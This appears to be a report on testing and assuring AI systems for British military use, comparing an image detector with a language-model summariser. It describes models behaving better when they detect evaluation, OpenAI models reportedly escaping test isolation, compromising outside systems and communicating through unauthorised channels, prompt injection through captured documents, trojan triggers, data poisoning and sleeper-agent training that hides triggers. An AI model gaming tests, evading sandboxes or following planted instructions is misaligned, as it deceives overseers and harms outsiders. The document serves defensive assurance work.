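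*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task designed to tempt a model into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single, rather obvious trap.

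By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

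The two findings can be reconciled. The line in peralice's experiment gave the model a strong hint about the benchmark's purpose by stating that it measured behaviour. A model may look better than it is if it guesses the purpose correctly and worse if it guesses wrongly, so the team wouldn't know whether a test score was too high or too low.

Developers and their testers haven't settled how much evaluation awareness matters. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Changing supplier is unlikely to avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning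 to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within months.

A language model can behave differently when it appears to be in a test, and that appearance may be present in every trial and absent in service. Running 3,000 trials instead of 300 would tighten the bound on the failure rate under test, but would not reduce the uncertainty about how much that rate differs from the one in service. An image detector does not distinguish tests from operations, so identical images get the same result in both. It can still do badly in operations because the test images were too clean, but engineers can look for that difference and correct it.

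Even so, the 96% figure should not be applied to the summariser. It comes from tests of whether a model will misbehave, which tend to involve contrived temptations. A night of ordinary situation reports contains fewer clues that the model is being tested, and a model has little reason to leave out a warning when it believes nobody is checking. It might still take more care over a summary that looked like a test.

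### Realistic trials and checks in service

The headquarters can remove many of the clues that reveal a trial. Messages from military exercises usually carry an exercise marking, and invented reports may name units or places that do not exist. The team should strip the markings and, where it can, use real reports. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in its first year, similarly proposes taking test prompts directly from recorded interactions with users. AISI also warned that automated tests do not mirror real use and that the science was too new to certify a system as safe.

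Replaying real nights works particularly well for a summariser that does its job in one step. The model's output depends on its input, its weights and chance, so it can't distinguish a replay from the original if the team sends the same reports with the same instructions, format and settings. Even a changed date can make the replay distinguishable, so the team has to copy the whole request. An agent is much harder to test this way because the team has to simulate the tools and networks it uses, and any flaw in the simulation could help the agent recognise the test.

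Replays cannot cover events that have not happened yet, so the team will still need some invented nights. To check how sensitive the model is to being tested, the team can run each invented night twice, with and without a sentence explaining that the exercise tests whether summaries include every warning. A large difference would show that results from invented nights are unreliable, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, since the model may have treated both runs as tests.

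Before relying on the summariser, the headquarters could also run it alongside the officers who already write the morning page. Nobody would act on its output, but the reports, the time pressure and the network would be real. Sixty nights without a failure would support a failure rate below about 5% if the nights were independent. The bound would be somewhat higher if they all came from the same operation.

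Checks can continue in service. If officers compared one randomly chosen summary in five with the original reports, they would check 73 a year, and finding no errors in that time would support an upper bound of about 4% on the error rate. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about agents can only come from service, so the decision to field one has to remain open to revision. But a commander may act on a bad summary before an officer finds the error.

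Service data also represents only the conditions in which it was collected. A year without failures in a quiet sector would give the risk owner good evidence about performance in quiet sectors. On the first night of a major attack, the reports would be longer, more contradictory and more hurriedly typed, so the 4% bound would not apply to them.

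## Adversarial inputs and hidden triggers

A failure rate from random trials is a fair guide to performance in service only if nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail. An enemy who knew that a headquarters used a summariser would try to do that, for example by leaving text where patrols were likely to find and report it. A more patient enemy might tamper with the model before the ministry bought it.

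In JSP 936, MOD plans for both adversarial inputs and hidden triggers. Teams must analyse reasonable security threats in the intended operating context, and should include supply chains and data chains (paragraph 79). The analysis must also cover misleading inputs and poisoned training data (paragraph 197). Teams must put safeguards in place for development and use (paragraph 80). They should also reduce the attack surface, the places where an adversary can influence the system, and must tell the risk owner about every known remaining weakness (paragraph 81). MOD warns that traditional security methods may not keep up with AI, and asks for continuous assurance instead (paragraph 195).

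An attacker can target the detector through anything its camera can see or the images that trained it, and the summariser through any report, any text quoted in a report, or the supplier's training text.

### Robustness for an image classifier

MOD uses "robust" broadly, for a system that responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. Researchers who study image classifiers usually mean something narrower that they can check mathematically. A classifier f is robust at an image x if no sufficiently small change alters its label:

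f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2. An analyst could not see the difference between x and x′, so if the label for x was right, a different label for x′ must be wrong. Attackers can often find changes this small that make ordinary classifiers mislabel an image.

Testing cannot rule out adversarial inputs, because even a small image has too many permitted versions to try. If each pixel's brightness can change by up to two levels, for example, each pixel can take five values. Formal verification can cover all the versions at once. In one method, the verifier replaces each pixel's value with a range, so a brightness of 100 becomes 98 to 102. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take. If the lowest possible score for "tank" is above the highest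 possible score for every other category, no permitted change can alter the label.

If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges become looser with each layer. Exact methods can settle these cases, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so they are practical mainly for small networks. Larger networks tend to get looser or statistical guarantees.

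A team might prove that 1,640 of its 2,000 test images are robust to any change of up to two levels per pixel (ε = 2). The proof is very strong evidence for a narrow claim, but it doesn't show that the labels were right or that the next image will be robust. It also doesn't cover most of what an enemy would do to a real vehicle, since mud, netting and paint change pixels by far more than two levels.

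### Why text has no equally clear bound

The definition works for images because a tiny change in brightness does not alter what they show. In text, changing one character can turn "enemy 2 km north" into "enemy 7 km north", and the summary should change too. A patrol could also reword its entire report without altering the meaning, and the summary should then convey the same facts. The number of changed characters is therefore a poor measure of whether the output should change.

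A team can set an artificial bound by listing permitted synonyms for each word and requiring the same result for every combination. Researchers have verified small text classifiers this way. But the list covers only substitutions the team thought of. A summary also has no label to compare, so the team would first need a rule for deciding when two summaries are equivalent, which is the test-oracle problem again. Finally, a commercial language model is far too large for exact verification.

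The summariser's lack of formal verification is a fairly small disadvantage, because the detector's proofs cover so few realistic attacks. The larger difference is that an attacker can use text to give the summariser a new task as well as cause errors, while paint on a vehicle can only cause a wrong detection.

### Instructions hidden in reports

A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but this training does not guarantee that they will. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the material that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a captured letter might contain a line addressed to any software that reads it. An officer would find the line odd and carry on, but a model might follow it and produce a fluent summary that omits something important.

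Checking that a report follows the standard format does not make the letter safe, because the letter would be in the remarks field, where any text is valid. Database engineers faced a similar problem with commands hidden in data, and largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. No equally dependable separation exists for language models, because a model has to interpret the reports to summarise them.

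Military reports are full of legitimate instructions, so a filter strict enough to block every sentence that resembles one would remove some of the information that the headquarters needs. For example, "All units to avoid the northern bridge" is an order that the commander's summary should probably include.

The team can measure part of the risk by adding harmless instructions to exercise reports, such as a request to use a particular word, and counting how often the summariser follows them. Agents are harder to test this way. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent chooses its sources while it is running, so a team cannot list beforehand all the text the model will read. Limits enforced outside the model can reduce the damage when the model follows a planted instruction.

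### TrojAI's results on images and language

An enemy with access to the model before the ministry acquired it could hide a trigger in it. The compromised model, often called a trojan, behaves normally until a particular phrase or pattern appears, so it would pass ordinary trials. Searching for the trigger by brute force is impractical, because three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years.

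The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to find better ways of detecting hidden triggers. It began with image classifiers and later included language models, which makes it an unusually direct test of whether an assurance method transfers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of contests. The testers trained 19,264 models, put triggers in about half, and withheld many of the models from the research teams. The teams then submitted programs that estimated how likely each withheld model was to be compromised. They had to judge models that another organisation had built, as a ministry does when it buys one.

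The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detection program gives a randomly chosen compromised model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the best results reported for five of the rounds:

| Round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
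| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

In a small 2024 test with easily found triggers, trojan detection appeared to transfer perfectly to language models. Because the test was so limited, its result is compatible with the position of Reese and colleagues, who call large language models a security crisis and say that the variety of possible inputs and triggers makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

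*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only six of the 12 models were compromised. Even if a program flagged all six, its true miss rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 for the miss rate p, the same calculation that produces the rule of three.

The triggers and the responses to them were also fixed phrases that the models had memorised. Given the first word of a trigger, a compromised model would often supply the rest. BAIT, one of the winning programs, exploited the same weakness in the responses. It tried each entry in the model's vocabulary as a possible start of a hidden response, then looked for continuations that the model produced with unusual confidence. BAIT also averaged 0.98 on a larger set of 125 language models, most of which its developers had prepared themselves, so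 its success was not due to chance. But it depended on the hidden response being a fixed sequence of words. The testers later built models in which the trigger changed the meaning of the response, for instance by adding an advertisement for an invented product to a correct answer.

Training a language model from scratch was too expensive, so the testers modified public models, and the inspectors could compare each result with the original. The testers had trained the early image classifiers from different random starting points, which made comparison harder. The method that scored 0.99 in 2022 initially scored only 0.54 and 0.44 on two other sets of image models with random starting points. Sorting the learned numbers before comparing them raised those scores to 0.87 and 0.90.

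The perfect scores also did not always hold when triggers worked less reliably. When testers ran the four best programs from the language-model round on models with such triggers, the AUC fell to roughly chance in the worst case. The same kind of change had lowered scores by a median of less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question-answering models. A trigger that works half the time may still be enough for an enemy who can plant text every week.

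Methods did not always transfer between image tasks either. On object detection, the 2022 method scored 0.52, while a method based on reconstructing the trigger scored 0.93. Some programs also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass.

Removing a trigger was harder, and the results were clearly worse for language models. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of normal performance the model kept. A repair that cut the success rate from 100% to 40% and kept 90% of performance would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best image-classifier repair scored at least 0.94, and the best language-model repair scored 0.52. The two contests used different triggers and performance tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a ministry that found a trigger in a language model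 would be wise to replace the model.

Trojan detection therefore applies only partly to general-purpose language models. A clean scan of a downloaded model can support the claim that it probably contains no trigger that reliably produces a fixed response. It is much weaker evidence about subtler triggers, and about the largest commercial models, because TrojAI's language models had at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the methods also need the model's weights, which suppliers of closed models do not normally provide.

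### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Attackers can create a hidden trigger by poisoning the training data with examples that teach the unwanted behaviour. Inspecting each batch of data and rejecting the bad ones may not prevent this. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a batch can be almost harmless alone but harmful when combined with clean data.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the lists for Michael alone did not have this effect, and using twenty times as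 many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data helps training link German to the name instead of the number task. The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on those lists alone tends to link German to the task, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or any influence of German.

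The effect also occurs outside language models, so it is also a concern for detector teams. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding 9,000 correctly labelled images raised the rate at which a hidden mark caused a particular error from 9.8% to 60.5%. The language models in the study were small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and one of them learned the German trigger from poisoned data alone when given enough of it.

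An inspector reading the number lists would find nothing wrong with them, and could train a test model on the suspect batch and still find nothing. The clean batch would also pass, since nothing in it has been tampered with. Inspecting batches separately is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on all of them. The team has to test the model trained on the full mixture, and test it again whenever someone adds data. MOD also requires teams to assure and record where data came from (paragraph 161), which narrows down who could have tampered with it, but the supplier holds those records for a commercial model.

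If the headquarters downloads a model and trains it further on its own trusted reports, those reports might supply the contrast that a hidden trigger needs. Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run, so it is unclear whether clean data added later would have the same effect.

### What red-teaming can show

In red-teaming, people or programs play the enemy and try to make the system fail. One success proves a weakness exists. The red team can also record how much time, skill and access the attack required, which helps the risk owner judge who else could carry it out. After a repair, the team can repeat the attack to see whether it still works.

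A repair that passes this check may still be incomplete. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which researchers gave models hidden triggers for bad behaviour and then tried to train that behaviour away. Training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

Finding no attack is much weaker evidence. It shows only that these testers did not succeed with the access and time they had. The rule of three does not help here, because an enemy does not choose attacks at random and can reuse a single successful one until somebody notices. Richard and colleagues note that developers cannot interpret the internal workings of frontier models, so testers rely mainly on watching how a model responds to the inputs they select, and new kinds of failure can appear after deployment.

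A ministry can check a red team the same way it checks the officers who mark summaries, in this case by planting weaknesses in copies of the system. Suppose the risk owner initially puts the chance that the summariser has a serious weakness at 10%. If the red team finds two of ten planted weaknesses and then finds none in the real system, that chance falls only to about 8%. If it finds nine of the ten planted weaknesses and none in the real system, the chance falls to about 1%. Both figures assume that a real weakness would be as easy to find as the planted ones.

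## Changes after approval: updates, memory and tools

Trials, trigger scans and red-team exercises describe the system as it was on the day of the test. A risk owner can rely on an old result only while it still describes the system in service, a condition known as evidence currency. Keeping evidence current for a detector mostly requires good record-keeping. But a language model can change without anyone recording it, and an agent with a memory can change every time someone uses it.

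### Freeze, test, field and retest

Armed forces usually keep test evidence current by freezing the software. Testers evaluate a fixed version, and the force deploys exactly that version. Anyone who wants to alter it has to declare the change, and testers then repeat some or all of the tests.

Suppose a contractor retrains the detector on images of snow. Under paragraph 172 of JSP 936, the team must test both new and existing behaviours. It would test the new version on snow, then rerun the old summer images to check whether performance had got worse (regression testing). MOD warns in particular of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. The team must also show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantive change to the system hosting the AI, such as a new processor or operating system (paragraph 176).

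As well as responding to declared changes, teams must monitor the operational environment to check that the system is still within its operational design domain (ODD) (paragraph 179), and monitor the system's performance (paragraph 180). If they intend to modify the AI, they must have procedures for keeping its behaviour acceptable (paragraph 181).

A frozen summariser can follow the same pattern, but its regression tests are less sensitive because serious errors are rare. Suppose the old version left out a warning on six of 300 nights and the new version did so on 12, including three of the same nights. McNemar's test gives (|9 − 3| − 1)²/12 ≈ 2.1, below the 3.84 threshold, so the team couldn't tell whether the failure rate had doubled or the difference was due to chance.

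### Changes that nobody declares

The summariser's behaviour depends on the model, the supplier's servers, the written instructions, any connected tools and anything it stores. Different people control these, and only some of the changes would prompt a retest:

| Change | Who makes it | Would it prompt a retest? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Supplier, with notice | Yes, under paragraph 172 |
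| Different model or server setup at the same address | Supplier, perhaps without notice | Only if someone detects it |
| Reworded instructions | Headquarters staff | It should, but staff may see it as ordinary use |
| New tool or data source | Headquarters, or an ally connecting its system | Yes, if the team considers it substantive (paragraph 176) |
| Stored memory | The system, in normal use | Only if the team planned for it under paragraph 181 |

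With ordinary software, the customer decides when to adopt a new version of a component. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that customers of hosted language models lack this control, because the provider can change the model, its safety rules or its servers while customers keep sending requests to the same address, or endpoint.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers and looked for sudden, lasting shifts in the probabilities that each model gave to possible first pieces of its answer. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of at least one in a year.

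The rate varied widely between providers. One averaged 2.2 changes a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in 6.9 years of combined tracking. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year. Nearly all the suspected changes affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. Two providers replied to questions but would not give details, so the researchers could not confirm what had changed. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a popular example in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, supposedly with no change of version, but Chauvin and colleagues note that the versions compared were openly different.

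This method needs probabilities that many suppliers do not provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change in the model makes one of them more likely. In 23 days, eight of 53 monitored endpoints changed. One change matched a public notice that the provider was sending requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so the rate is a poor guide to how often models would change under a military contract. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year, and a headquarters could easily run them. An alarm would show that something had changed, but not whether the summaries were now worse.

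Even the supplier may not know that a model's answers have changed. The same paper describes faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

A ministry can prevent the supplier from silently changing the model by running a fixed copy on its own network. Its staff can still change the instructions, and even an added reminder can make a model refuse legitimate requests. Paragraph 162 partly addresses this by requiring teams to keep all data that influences the AI's output under configuration management, or formal version control. MOD placed this requirement among its rules for training data, but the wording would also cover instructions and stored memory.

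Memory is the hardest of these to control. Suppose an officer tells the summariser on Monday that vehicles near a certain quarry are routine, and the system stores the remark. On Thursday its summary leaves out an armoured column near the quarry. The model, instructions and tools are the same ones the team tested, but the team tested them with an empty memory.

### What established tests assume about a system

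Richard and colleagues studied how far military testing methods still work for agents. They collected 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. A practice counted only if the document showed what testers examined, at what stage and against what criterion. The researchers also interviewed about a dozen people in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They then identified what each practice assumed about the system under test and whether an agent would violate those assumptions.

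They identified seven troublesome properties of agents. An agent can keep memory between sessions, adjust its own priorities, gain connections to new tools and take actions that nobody listed in advance. It can also choose its own sources, accumulate variation from step to step and delegate work to other agents. These properties weaken eight assumptions, which the researchers sorted into four groups. For three of the groups they proposed narrower claims, ten in all, that an assurance case might still support:

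| Group | Assumptions behind established tests | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample them; they know the inputs in advance; the connected tools are fixed | The agent is trusted only for a delimited role; reviewers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer; software checks serious actions against rules beforehand |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process; evidence stays valid until a declared change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can separate real change from ordinary variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was warranted; corrections reach everything that depends on the error in time |
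| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Testers have measured how the assembled system departs from its parts; they can observe messages between agents; they can trace failures to their origin; they can detect behaviour that appears only in the assembly |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene | None assessed |

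On this account, the weak point of an assurance case is the argument that its test results apply to the agent in service. A team could run every test properly and report the results accurately, yet have no good reason to think that they do. Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about such systems. The ten narrower claims could be supported, but only if the methods for testing them mature. Many of those methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

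The study has substantial limits. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and the researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no experiment, so their finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions is a reasoned prediction. They also excluded language models that answer one request at a time and retain nothing. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the summariser as long as it starts afresh each night, but it would if the headquarters gave the summariser a memory.

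Their case is strongest on whether evidence stays current, because it depends only on the premise that stored information affects later behaviour. One of their five scenarios shows how this could happen at sea.

### A naval picture passed between watches

A group of warships uses an agent to maintain its common operating picture, a shared map of the vessels and aircraft around it. The agent combines data from ships' radar, patrol aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports. When the picture has a gap, the agent queries the source it rates most likely to fill it, and it carries the picture over from one watch to the next. This outline comes from Richard and colleagues, but the incident below is an invented example.

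Before approval, the team tests the agent on 200 recorded situations. The agent starts each one with an empty memory. It passes, and the team records the versions of the model, software and tools.

At 02:00, radar picks up a slow contact at the edge of its range. An allied report mentions fishing boats nearby, so the agent labels the contact a fishing boat and stores the label. Nobody has seen the vessel. At 04:00 the watch changes, and the relieving officer sees the contact marked as a fishing boat on the map, beside ships that aircrew have identified by eye. The map does not distinguish inferences from observations, so the officer has no reason to question the label.

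An hour later, a patrol aircraft becomes available. Because the contact already has an identification, the agent directs its query to another area, so the original guess prevents the observation that could have corrected it. At the next change of watch, at 08:00, the label is six hours old and is about to be passed to a second officer. If the vessel is a hostile warship, the group may sail too close to it.

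The configuration records and test results are still correct, but the tests were run on an agent with an empty memory, and no declared change has triggered a retest. Monitoring under paragraph 180 would catch the error only if someone compared the map with an independent source, and the agent influences which sources people consult.

Freezing the memory would restore the tested configuration, but the agent could then no longer keep a picture of the situation from one watch to the next, which is its purpose. A less drastic improvement is to store the source and time of each item, so that the map could show "inferred, two hours old" at the first handover. Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems seldom record this information.

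The team could also test the memory directly by rerunning the 200 situations with one wrong identification planted in the agent's memory each time, keeping everything else fixed, and counting how often the agent seeks a new observation. If the agent did so in only 30 cases, the team would know before deployment that wrong labels tend to persist. The test covers only the kinds of mistake that the testers thought to plant.

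Once the agent is in service, the team can compare it with a frozen copy that keeps the model, settings and starting memory from the approval tests. Suppose both receive the same 100 live inputs each week. Two runs of the frozen copy choose different sources on six inputs, while the copy and the fielded agent differ on 19. That gap is probably too large to be chance, so the memory is affecting behaviour. The effect may not be harmful, since the fielded agent should act differently after learning real facts about the area, so an officer would have to review the 19 cases. The comparison also requires the old model to stay available, which the supplier of a hosted service may not guarantee.

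Finally, somebody has to be able to correct the error everywhere it was recorded. If a helicopter crew identifies the warship at 09:00, the correction has to reach the map, the handover notes, the copies on allied ships and the agent's list of gaps to fill, before anyone acts on them.

### Errors over many steps

The naval agent's mistake took several steps to become dangerous, and agents often take dozens of steps to finish a task. If each step of a 50-step task independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, the agent would need to succeed on about 99.98% of steps.

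The 61% figure is an illustration because it assumes that steps are independent, which real steps are not. Errors may cluster in difficult tasks. With an average success rate of 99% per step, the share of tasks free of errors could be anywhere from 50%, if no task had more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same 1% of tasks.

Mistakes also affect later steps. Once the agent had labelled the contact a fishing boat, looking elsewhere for gaps was a sensible choice based on a false premise. A tester who checked that step alone, with correct information in the memory, would have passed it. But an agent that notices and repairs a mistake can still complete the task. The team has to run whole tasks to find out the combined effect.

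*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. The results differed by type of reliability:

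| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low for all models |
| Performance after rewording | Varied widely, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Performance after tool faults or format changes | Mostly good |
| Match between stated confidence and success rate | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Whether confidence separates successes from failures | Generally better on airline tasks, not on general ones |
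| Rule violations, such as wrong refunds | Less frequent in the newest models |

One measure of an agent's consistency across repeated runs is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a given task. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a buyer has to look at accuracy as well.

Reliability will follow from capability on tasks that agents have almost mastered. An agent that succeeded on 99% of runs of every task would score about 0.96 for consistency without special effort. But a military user will often want help with tasks near the limit of what the agent can do. The confidence results matter most for a headquarters. If low confidence dependably marked the failures, officers could check only the doubtful cases, but results on the general tasks give little support for that.

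Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, and did not test attacks. They used a language model to judge rule violations. Newer models have appeared since, so the trend is more useful than the individual scores.

Test results for single agents may not apply to a team of agents. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, although attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. A ministry that adds a second agent to an approved system therefore needs to test the combined system.

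### When the test range fails

Tests of agents also depend on the test range, the controlled environment where the tests run. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models also communicated through unauthorised channels.

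This was a failure of both the range and the models. It harmed outsiders, and it undermines the assumption that the runs were independent trials, because they shared information. OpenAI has since said that test environments need to advance along with the models. A military range for agents would need its own monitoring so that testers could show that each run took place under the reported conditions.

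### Evaluation through a system's life

MOD already plans to move away from a single test before acceptance. Its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a guidance document updated in January 2026, sets out an approach called Future Advantage Through Evaluation. The document lists AI among the developments that strain established testing. Evaluation would continue throughout a system's life and combine simulations, test ranges and data from equipment used in exercises and operations. One reason is that some software may need updates within minutes or hours.

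The approach partly suits the summariser, because its reports and summaries are already digital and every night in service can become a test case. Rapid updates are a bigger problem, because officers cannot mark a full trial within hours. An update made that quickly leaves time only for automatic checks, such as searching the new summaries for warnings that officers listed in an earlier trial.

The team could agree in advance which changes need only those checks. A correction to the page layout might qualify, but a new model would need a full trial. American guidance on medical devices, which Richard and colleagues suggest as a precedent, lets manufacturers get approval for a limited range of future modifications. But a small change is harder to define for a language model, because rewording a few instructions can alter its behaviour substantially.

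MOD also describes a shift "from testing performance to coaching it". Using test results to improve a system is sensible, but once developers have used a night's results for coaching, those results can no longer serve as the separate verification data that JSP 936 requires.

### What monitoring would have to measure

The most direct measure is how often the summariser omits something important, but a change in that rate takes a long time to detect. Suppose an unannounced update raises the rate from 1% to 4%, and officers check one summary in five. They would need to check 25 summaries on average to find one with an omission, which would take about four months. Even then, a single omission would not prove that anything had changed.

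A headquarters would therefore need faster signals as well, each of which gives only part of the answer:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to fixed test prompts | A change in the model or servers | Whether the summaries got worse |
| Number, length and vocabulary of reports | Inputs unlike those in the trial | Misleading content in an ordinary-looking report |
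| Sources an agent consults and the order of its actions | A change in how it works | Whether the new way is wrong |
| Age and origin of stored items | Old guesses still in use | Recent errors |
| Officers' checks against the original reports | Actual omissions | Errors in summaries that nobody checks |

These signals need a baseline of normal variation. The baseline should not rely on automatic updates alone, because a gradual decline would then count as normal and never raise an alarm. Richard and colleagues recommend pairing self-updating baselines with a fixed reference.

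Some important changes may produce the same monitoring signals whether they are justified or mistaken. An agent might move a bridge to the top of its list because new intelligence made the bridge more important, or because it misread the commander's intent. The monitor would record the same new priority in both cases, so someone who knows the intent has to judge which reason applies.

Nobody has established how much change should trigger a retest. Suppose approval lapses if officers find omissions in at least two of 30 checked summaries. If the true omission rate were 1%, approval would lapse about 4% of the time. If the rate were 4%, approval would lapse only 34% of the time, so the rule would usually miss a fourfold increase. Checking every summary would produce 30 results in a month instead of six, but it would take up much of the time the summariser was meant to save.

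The risk owner can still write expiry conditions into the approval and name someone to enforce them. For example, approval might lapse after six months, after any detected change in the hosted model, or when staff connect a new tool. The watchkeeper would then go back to writing the summary by hand until the retest was complete.

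## Commercial language models in allied forces

Allied forces already use commercial language models for staff work, so outsiders can compare what the forces have disclosed with the kinds of evidence an assurance case needs. Most disclosures are about security. Security accreditation is an official decision that a system may hold information up to a stated level of sensitivity. It depends on factors such as who can access the system and whether data can leak out. A summariser could pass every security check and still leave a minefield out of the morning summary. Evidence of reliable performance has to come from trials in which someone grades the summaries.

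### British oversight and staffing

By October 2025, 17 British defence organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each officer submits a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, on how the organisation complies with the Ministry of Defence's AI policy. In its public report on these statements, the ministry names no AI system in service and gives no test results.

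The report's findings are mostly about organisation. Over half of the bodies had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they were not yet exploiting AI. The most significant challenge across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This shortage directly affects test evidence, because testing needs people who can decide how many nights to test, notice that ten runs of the same night are not ten independent trials, and question a supplier's figures.

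The MOD concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That may be right, but the conclusion is based on the organisations' accounts of themselves, and outsiders can't see the evidence behind those accounts. The report ends with a useful note on how it was produced. People wrote it, used AI tools to check spelling and summarise material, and reviewed the results. The note doesn't name the tools.

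### Three British uses

Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's procurement arm, develops software with commercial cloud tools, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment and Support* (2025) reproduces a September 2025 answer in which the defence minister Luke Pollard said that all such use "is assured through Secure by Design" and follows MOD policy on AI. Secure by Design is a method for building cyber security into a system throughout its life, so it supports a claim about security. The reference to MOD policy implies more, because where JSP 936 applies, a team must have demonstrated performance in a defined operating context, and a record of this should exist. Pollard did not describe such a record, but short parliamentary answers rarely include that much detail.

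The ministry has disclosed less about the AI it used for the Strategic Defence Review. Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome* (October 2024) reported that AI was helping officials analyse more than 8,000 responses, which contained over 2.2 million words. The outlet then asked which program it was and who owned it. Its follow-up article, *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed but is segregated from networks*, reported that the program was kept separate from networks, but that the review's secretariat refused to name it on the grounds that doing so would probably harm strategy and operational capability.

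The refusal is no evidence that officials skipped testing, but a test would have taken little staff time. At 200 words a minute, one person could read all 2.2 million words in about 180 hours. Two officials could each read the same random sample of 400 responses in about nine hours, list the main points, and count how many the AI had missed or distorted. The officials may have done this, but the published answers do not show whether they did.

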